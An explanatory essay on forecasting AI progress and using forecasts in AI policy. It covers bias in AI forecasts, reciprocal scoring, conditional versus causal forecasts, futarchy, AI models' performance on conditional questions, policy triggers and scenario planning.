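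Long horizons make the problem worse. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after people answered them. The forecaster Nuño Sempere points out that such questions give people few chances to predict, check and improve. His *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* also reviews the evidence on long-range forecasts of world politics. In one project, experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. In another, forecasts of slow-moving variables 25 years ahead earned a Brier score of 0.07 (0 is perfect), but always stating the base rate would earn the same score on events that happen 7 or 8% of the time.

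Trends change, and it takes a while to be sure that they have. AI progress sped up in 2024. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread gains in low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of solving a problem. He had been treating the rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

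Short-term questions reward *predicting little change*, as the export-control questions did. In Sempere's example, a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. After 20 years, there is a 67% chance that a forecaster who said 0% each year has a better record than one who correctly said 2%. Even in the long run, the expected Brier scores are 0.0200 for the 0% forecaster and 0.0196 for the 2% forecaster, so no realistic number of questions would show which one to trust.

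### A bias, or one surprising run?

Alexander writes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. If so, using better forecasters won't solve the problem, because AI systems that match superforecasters on general questions also underestimate AI progress. He also reports that some experts don't think there is a problem. Forecasters with sound methods will sometimes be surprised, and when the outcomes they forecast share a cause, they will be surprised by many of them at once.

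The older record supports those experts. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus. Prieto (2023) pooled the results in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. The forecasts were only slightly better than chance, but he found no evidence that they were too high or too low overall. Pooling can hide opposite biases on different kinds of question, so this is evidence against a general bias about AI, but not against a bias on a particular topic such as benchmarks.

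The repeated misses, however, are evidence of bias. General forecasters were too low in 2022, in the second half of 2025, in April 2026 and again that summer, and they could have learned from each miss before the next. Suppose a biased group comes out too low in 80% of rounds and an unbiased group in 50%. If the rounds were independent, four low rounds in a row would favour bias by (0.8 / 0.5)^4, or 6.6 to 1. But the later rounds all fall within the same acceleration. If the correlation between rounds is 0.5, the four rounds are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, and the odds shrink to about 2 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should then put the probability of bias at 68%, rather than the 87% implied by independent rounds.

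The forecasts people remember are also a somewhat selective sample, since an article about a wrong forecast on a Millennium problem is more interesting than one about an accurate forecast of RE-Bench. The fuller record also includes overestimates. Forecasters overestimated public concern about AI and progress on SWE-Bench, and *AI 2027* overestimated the overall pace of progress. It is more likely than not that forecasters who made their names on other subjects are biased towards predicting slow progress in AI capability and revenue, but the case for a bias across all AI topics is weak.

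### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

For some questions, such as whether humans will go extinct, the outcome will come too late to be of any use. A forecast can also affect the outcome. If a high estimate of some risk persuades a government to act and its action prevents the harm, the forecaster may look wrong.

One substitute is reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict each other. The organisers ask a forecaster for her own probability and for her guess at the median answer of another group of careful forecasters. They pay her according to how close the guess is. If she expects the others to weigh the evidence well, predicting their answer takes much the same effort as working out the truth.

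The weakness of this method is that it rewards forecasters for agreeing with the group even when the group is wrong. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thought AI had a 30% chance of winning Olympiad gold. Scored against the superforecasters' 2.3%, her honest answer would have received a squared penalty of 0.077, while copying them would have received none. AI did win gold, so her penalty based on the outcome would have been 0.49 and theirs 0.95.

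The 2022 tournament included this kind of scoring. People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risks, according to a summary of the study behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. That could mean the risks are low, or only that people with typical opinions find it easier to guess typical opinions. Accuracy on the resolved questions doesn't show which explanation is right, since the Institute found almost no correlation between that accuracy and any view of long-term risk.

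Another substitute is a panel vote on the outcome. For one LEAP question, forecasters estimated the probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that can outdo strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave 80%. Such questions must be worded exactly, and LEAP's organisers made a mistake in a similar one.

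In 2025 the organisers asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which their report first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers on a forum noticed that a share of votes is not a probability, and the organisers corrected the text that November.

The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The average share she expects is

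0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%

A second forecaster, who gives rapid progress a 20% chance but thinks the panel would choose "rapid" only 7% of the time when it hasn't happened, expects 21.6%. The two answers are almost the same, although one forecaster thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as the other does. The best answer also depends on the scoring. If the organisers penalise the distance from the true share rather than the square of that distance, the first forecaster should answer 15%, the most likely result.

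Correcting the report could not fix the data, because at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and nobody knows how many others did. The organisers replied that the problem did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence, and that they wanted to be able to check the panel's accuracy later. They could have asked each panellist for their own probability of rapid progress and, separately, for the expected vote. That would have shown what panellists believed and still left a question to score.

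### Repairing a forecasting method

A team whose forecasts have been wrong several times in the same direction can adjust its later forecasts to compensate, but its record will justify smaller adjustments than the team might want.

1. *Keep records.* For each forecast, write down the date, the probability or interval, the reasons, and the starting value with its own date. The last item would have exposed the stale revenue figure in the AI Digest survey. Keep the source for each outcome too, because outcomes can change. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

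2. *Score each type of variable separately.* Benchmarks, revenue, economic effects, public opinion and policy should each have their own line. Averaging over all subjects made the tournament's superforecasters look as good as its experts and hid how far below the AI results they had been.

3. *Widen the intervals.* Count how many past 90% intervals contained the outcome. Suppose it was 13 out of 20, or 65%. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 65% interval extends 0.93 standard deviations each way and a 90% interval extends 1.64, so the team's intervals should be about 1.76 times as wide on that scale. A forecast of 200 models with an interval of 100 to 400 is a factor of two each way. The new factor is 2^1.76 ≈ 3.4, which gives an interval of 59 to 680.

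4. *Compare every forecast with a simple trend.* Fix the trend rule in advance, and give it only the data that the forecasters had. If the rule for revenue in 2025 was "it will triple", it gives $19.2 billion from the corrected baseline, closer to the actual $30.4 billion than the forecasters' $16 billion. From the $4.7 billion that the forecasters saw, it gives $14.1 billion, and the forecasters win. For benchmark scores, extend the trend in odds and not in percentage points. A team that keeps losing to the trend should start from it and write down a reason for each departure.

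5. *Correct only part of the error.* In all four of the tournament's AI results the event happened, so the adjustment that fits those four best would turn every future forecast into 100%. A more sensible rule gives the record a weight that matches its real information. Suppose past revenue forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.9, and the team treats that record as worth two independent results and its existing method as worth four. The correction then gets a third of the weight, and a forecast of $200 billion is multiplied by 1.9^(1/3) ≈ 1.24 to give $248 billion. The full correction would give $380 billion.

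The same caution applies to the intervals in step 3, since seven misses with a common cause may be only as informative as one or two independent misses. A team could reasonably widen the intervals by half as much and check them again after the next round.

It should also publish the original forecast next to the corrected one, so that readers can see how much the correction changed it. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by the political scientists' group Bright Line Watch, lists its experts' median forecasts alongside versions adjusted for their measured pessimism. Todd forecast that the revenue of leading AI companies would be $225 billion at the end of 2026, and he now thinks this forecast may turn out too high.

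## Using forecasts to choose and time a policy

A policymaker needs to know what her action would change, but most forecasts describe what is likely to happen. A government can therefore have perfectly calibrated forecasts and still reject a law that works.

### When a good law looks harmful

Suppose a parliament will vote next year on whether AI companies must test their models for hacking ability before release. There is a 50% chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on a hospital before the vote, and such an attack would make the law much more likely to pass. Forecasters are estimating the chance of a far larger attack in the two years after the vote.

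| Before the vote | Chance | Law passes | Large attack with the law | Large attack without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| No incident | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The law reduces the danger in both rows. But an official who asks for one forecast if the law passes and another if it fails will get the opposite impression. Because the law usually follows an incident, 80% of the cases with the law had an incident, compared with 20% of the cases without it:

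- If the law passes: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%
- If the law fails: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

The law appears to add six percentage points of risk. To find its real effect, the official has to keep the chance of an incident at 50% in both cases:

- If parliament passes the law whatever happens: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%
- If parliament rejects it whatever happens: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

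The law therefore cuts the risk by 15 percentage points. Statisticians write the conditional forecast as P(attack | law) and the causal one as P(attack | do(law)), where "do" means somebody imposes the law.

Scoring the forecasts wouldn't expose the mistake. Over many such parliaments, large attacks would follow 34% of the laws that passed, so a forecaster who said 34% would be perfectly calibrated.

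Alexander explains that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. In the example, the official needs four forecasts of a large attack, one for each combination of the incident happening or not and the law passing or not. Ten yes-or-no variables would have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask people to forecast but feasible with AI. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The causal forecast will be wrong if the forecaster leaves out an important common cause of the law and the attack. It will also be wrong if she holds fixed something the law is meant to change, such as how many companies test their models.

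Breaking a forecast up this way also helps when advisers disagree. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, suggests that people forecast with each other's breakdowns as well as their own. Two advisers might then find they agree about the law's effect and disagree only about how likely an incident is, which would be a much easier argument to settle.

### Betting on decisions

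Some people want to choose policies with conditional prediction markets, which refund every bet if the condition doesn't come true. The economist Robin Hanson proposed governing this way and called it futarchy.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight objects that such markets give conditional probabilities, not causal ones. If the chair of Tesla's board fired Elon Musk, traders might conclude that she had turned against him and would damage the company in other ways. They could then expect a lower share price after a firing even if they thought a new chief executive would do better. A sudden government ban on an AI model would create the same problem, because traders would suspect that officials knew about a danger the public didn't.

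Promising to follow the market doesn't solve this. Suppose policy A has a 60% chance of working, while policy B has a 59% chance of always working and otherwise never works. The government will adopt whichever has the higher price, and traders expect to learn the truth about B before the market closes. A contract that pays $1 if B works is then worth almost $1, because if B turns out to be useless, the government will choose A and traders will get their money back. B's early price is therefore far above 59 cents and higher than A's, even though A looks slightly better on present evidence.

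In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices can mislead in such cases but thinks the problem is avoidable. It arises when new information comes out after traders set the price and before the government decides. He recommends announcing the time of a decision just before making it, and letting people with inside information trade. In the hospital example, everyone knows just before the vote whether there has been an incident. A forecast made then gives 40% with the law and 60% without it if there has been one, and 10% and 20% if there hasn't. Either pair shows that the law helps. Allowing insiders to trade is harder to accept in government because of the conflict of interest.

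Hanson also notes that prices conditional on random decisions avoid the bias. Parliaments are unlikely to choose laws at random, but a regulator could randomly choose which companies to inspect first, and forecasters could predict the effect of inspection.

### How well AI handles these questions

Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes an AI service that forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent. Consistency is useful, but consistent forecasts can still mislead, as the 34% and 28% forecasts do.

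Alexander reports in a November 2026 article that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. Experts he spoke to for the article thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

Language models also give forecasts that contradict each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for probabilities of related events in stock returns, then calculated how much a bettor could win for certain by exploiting the contradictions. More logical connections between events made the problem worse, and irrelevant details could make it ten times worse. An official can more simply check that the conditional forecasts average out to the overall one, as they must. In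 the hospital example, the conditional forecasts imply a 31% chance of a large attack, so if an AI gave the same two forecasts but an overall chance of 40%, its forecasts would be inconsistent.

Researchers can replay a strategy game with one thing changed, which is impossible with a real parliament. In June 2026, the Institute's researchers did this in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) using Freeciv, a game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete for territory. They copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government or the gold in its treasury, and played on from there. They called the causal results a demonstration, not a full test.

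A larger study, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The researchers replayed each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from the same point to get a good estimate of each event's true probability. They asked 24 AI models for forecasts, told them one fact from later in the game, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities, and asked again. When the fact made a real difference to the probability, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount.

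The average squared gap between a model's revised forecast and the true probability was 0.119. A simple rule that ignored the new fact and used the base rate from other games had a gap of 0.064, and no model beat it. However, the models' forecasts were on average about as good before they learned the fact as afterwards. Much of the error therefore came from poor initial forecasts of the game.

For causal questions, Lee and colleagues switched to a disease simulator. They told the models that 25%, 50% or 90% of a population would receive a vaccine on day 21 and asked how many people would then catch the disease. All 23 models in this comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, but such a forecast is easy to beat. Without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations.

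The researchers asked for the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, so these results probably understate what AI can do. But the conditional questions were about the game and the causal ones were about the disease, so we can't tell from the study whether a model would make the mistake of comparing the hospital law's 34% and 28%.

### Slow and rapid progress

LEAP, the Institute's expert panel, made a conditional comparison of this kind in its ninth survey. It asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the median expert's forecasts in two scenarios:

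| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

The comparison shows how much more worried the experts would be if they learned that progress had been rapid. If a planner considers only these two scenarios and raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her estimate of the risk by 2100 should rise from 3.6% to 6.8%.

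It doesn't show that a policy to slow AI down would reduce the risk from 10% to 2%. Progress might be rapid because companies are racing each other, and the racing could also make them careless. A law that slowed development without ending the race would leave that part of the risk in place. Banning large training runs in one country could also have quite different effects from a slowdown caused by the difficulty of the research.

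The experts probably do think speed itself matters. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt, which is a causal argument. But nobody asked them how much of the eight-point gap is due to speed. A better question for a government would specify the policy: "If the United States capped training compute in January 2028, how would the risk by 2100 compare with the risk in a world that was identical until that day but had no cap?"

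An official who wants to prepare for rapid progress rather than prevent it doesn't need a causal forecast. In the same survey, the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. A police force can use those figures to plan its staffing, whatever causes the difference between them.

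### Setting a trigger

Even a good policy can come too early or too late. Policymakers can decide the timing in advance by setting a trigger, which specifies an indicator, the level at which to act and the action to take. Setting the level lower causes more false alarms but fewer late ones.

Take the health ministry that could spend 15 million euros on security to prevent an attack costing its hospitals 100 million. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the attack is coming, and the ministry will start the work if AI models pass a certain score on a hacking test. With invented alarm rates, its average costs in millions of euros are:

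| Trigger score | Alarm in time if an attack is coming | False alarm if it isn't | Security work | Attack losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 50% | 8.9 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 80% | 15% | 4.2 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| 70% | 40% | 3% | 1.6 | 12.0 | 13.6 |

The middle trigger costs less than the other triggers, and less than always doing the work (15 million) or never doing it (20 million). About 43% of its alarms would still be false, so a minister would probably be wrong to scrap it after one false alarm. If an attack would cost more than 155 million, the lowest trigger is the better choice.

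The level also has to allow for the time the action takes. If an indicator doubles at a steady rate,

trigger level = danger level / 2^(time needed / doubling time)

Suppose a government wants new rules in place before AI can complete software tasks that take a person four weeks, or 160 working hours, and the rules take a year to write. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the government should start writing the rules when the length reaches 49 hours. If the length doubles about every three months, as it has recently, the government should start at 10 hours. The best models had already reached 12 hours in February 2026, so at the faster pace the government is late.

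Sarma and colleagues recommend that officials reassess their plans at clear points, such as when AI can complete multiweek software projects alone or has automated more than half of AI research. But they advise against trip wires that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, including professional exams, without any dramatic change in policy. People argue about what a milestone means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee.

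That is a good argument against automatic bans, but a weaker one against automatic first steps. A government could commit to hiring evaluators or opening a formal review when an indicator reaches a certain level. For drastic measures, reaching that level could instead start a 30-day deadline for ministers to decide whether to act and publish their reasons.

The right indicator depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can demonstrably do, even before its release, and would base aid to workers on observed job losses. Governments still have to build retraining and benefit programmes before those losses occur, because the programmes take years to set up.

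Politicians may wait for a disaster instead. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. A ministry with a carefully drafted law ready would be less likely to rush through a bad one after a disaster.

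### Measures without limits

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most about AI's role in their research. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) reported in October 2026 that neither company had proposed levels of its automation measures at which limits would apply. Companies do have thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

A limit could be useless if its level is chosen late. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, and if the odds kept growing at the rate they had since March, the share would pass 50% about six weeks later. Two data points can't support a confident forecast, but if a limit set at 50% took six months to apply, the share could easily pass 50% before then.

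Choosing a sensible level is also hard. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, some of whom doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for automated research. One warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger people worry about.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding instead. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause that work until they could. This gives a definite point at which to stop. But staff could understand every experiment and still be building something dangerous, so a regulator would also need capability triggers.

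### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a trigger gives companies a reason to stay just below it, or to release a model before the indicator reaches it. Publishing a forecast can change behaviour too. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. Chipmakers adopted it as a shared plan and worked to keep up with it, making it what Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

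Predictions about AI could work the same way. A forecast of rapid progress attracts money and talent, which may speed it up, while a forecast of slow progress may make investors and regulators complacent. If a government reads that a rival will soon have very powerful AI, it may hurry its own programme and cut back on safety tests.

A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. Suppose hospitals face a 30% risk of attack if they do nothing, and each percentage point in a published forecast persuades them to do enough to cut the risk by half a point. If the forecaster publishes 30%, the risk falls to 15% and the forecast is too high. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is the solution to

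p = 30% − 0.5 × p

which is 20%. Sometimes there is no such number. If hospitals do nothing when the forecast is below 20% and halve the risk when it is 20% or more, the true risk is 30% after any low forecast and 15% after any high one. Whatever the forecaster publishes will be wrong.

She can avoid the problem by publishing one forecast of 30% if hospitals do nothing and another of 15% if they improve their security. Both stay correct however the hospitals react, and together they show the hospitals how much the improvements would lower the risk.

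### Planning without good probabilities

For some decisions, nobody has a reliable probability. There is no base rate for how a society copes with AI that can do most human work, and experts disagree widely. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, recommends *scenario planning* in such cases, which means testing a policy against several plausible futures without first deciding which is most likely. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners already do this when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely one is.

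Here is an invented example, with each policy's total cost in millions of euros:

| Policy | Slow progress | Rapid progress, few companies | Rapid progress, many companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Build capacity to test models | 20 | 80 | 150 |
| License every large model | 60 | 70 | 200 |

Building test capacity costs at most 20 million more than the best policy for whichever future occurs, compared with at most 60 million more for licensing and 230 million more for waiting.

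The table also shows which forecast would be worth paying for. If the two rapid futures are equally likely, waiting is cheapest only when the chance of rapid progress is below about 10%. An official doesn't need a forecast that can tell a 30% chance from a 60% chance, because test capacity is cheapest at both.

The weakness of scenario planning is that somebody has to choose the scenarios. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* builds five, mainly from two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or many control development. Using so few variables lets planners think each scenario through, but they may leave out the scenario that matters.

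Adding variables soon makes the work unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield, who mostly examined one variable at a time because their variables had 486 possible combinations. This misses effects that appear only in combination. For example, rapid progress might be welcome if AI is easy to make safe and disastrous if it isn't. Another study, by Kilian and colleagues, had more than 15 million combinations and used expert forecasts to reduce them to four scenarios, so the result depends on the forecasts that planners had reason to doubt.

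Planners also bring probabilities back in when they decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Adding a very unlikely disaster to the table could make almost any precaution look wise. Sarma and colleagues warn that excessive precaution also does harm, such as preventing useful research, and that these harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count them.
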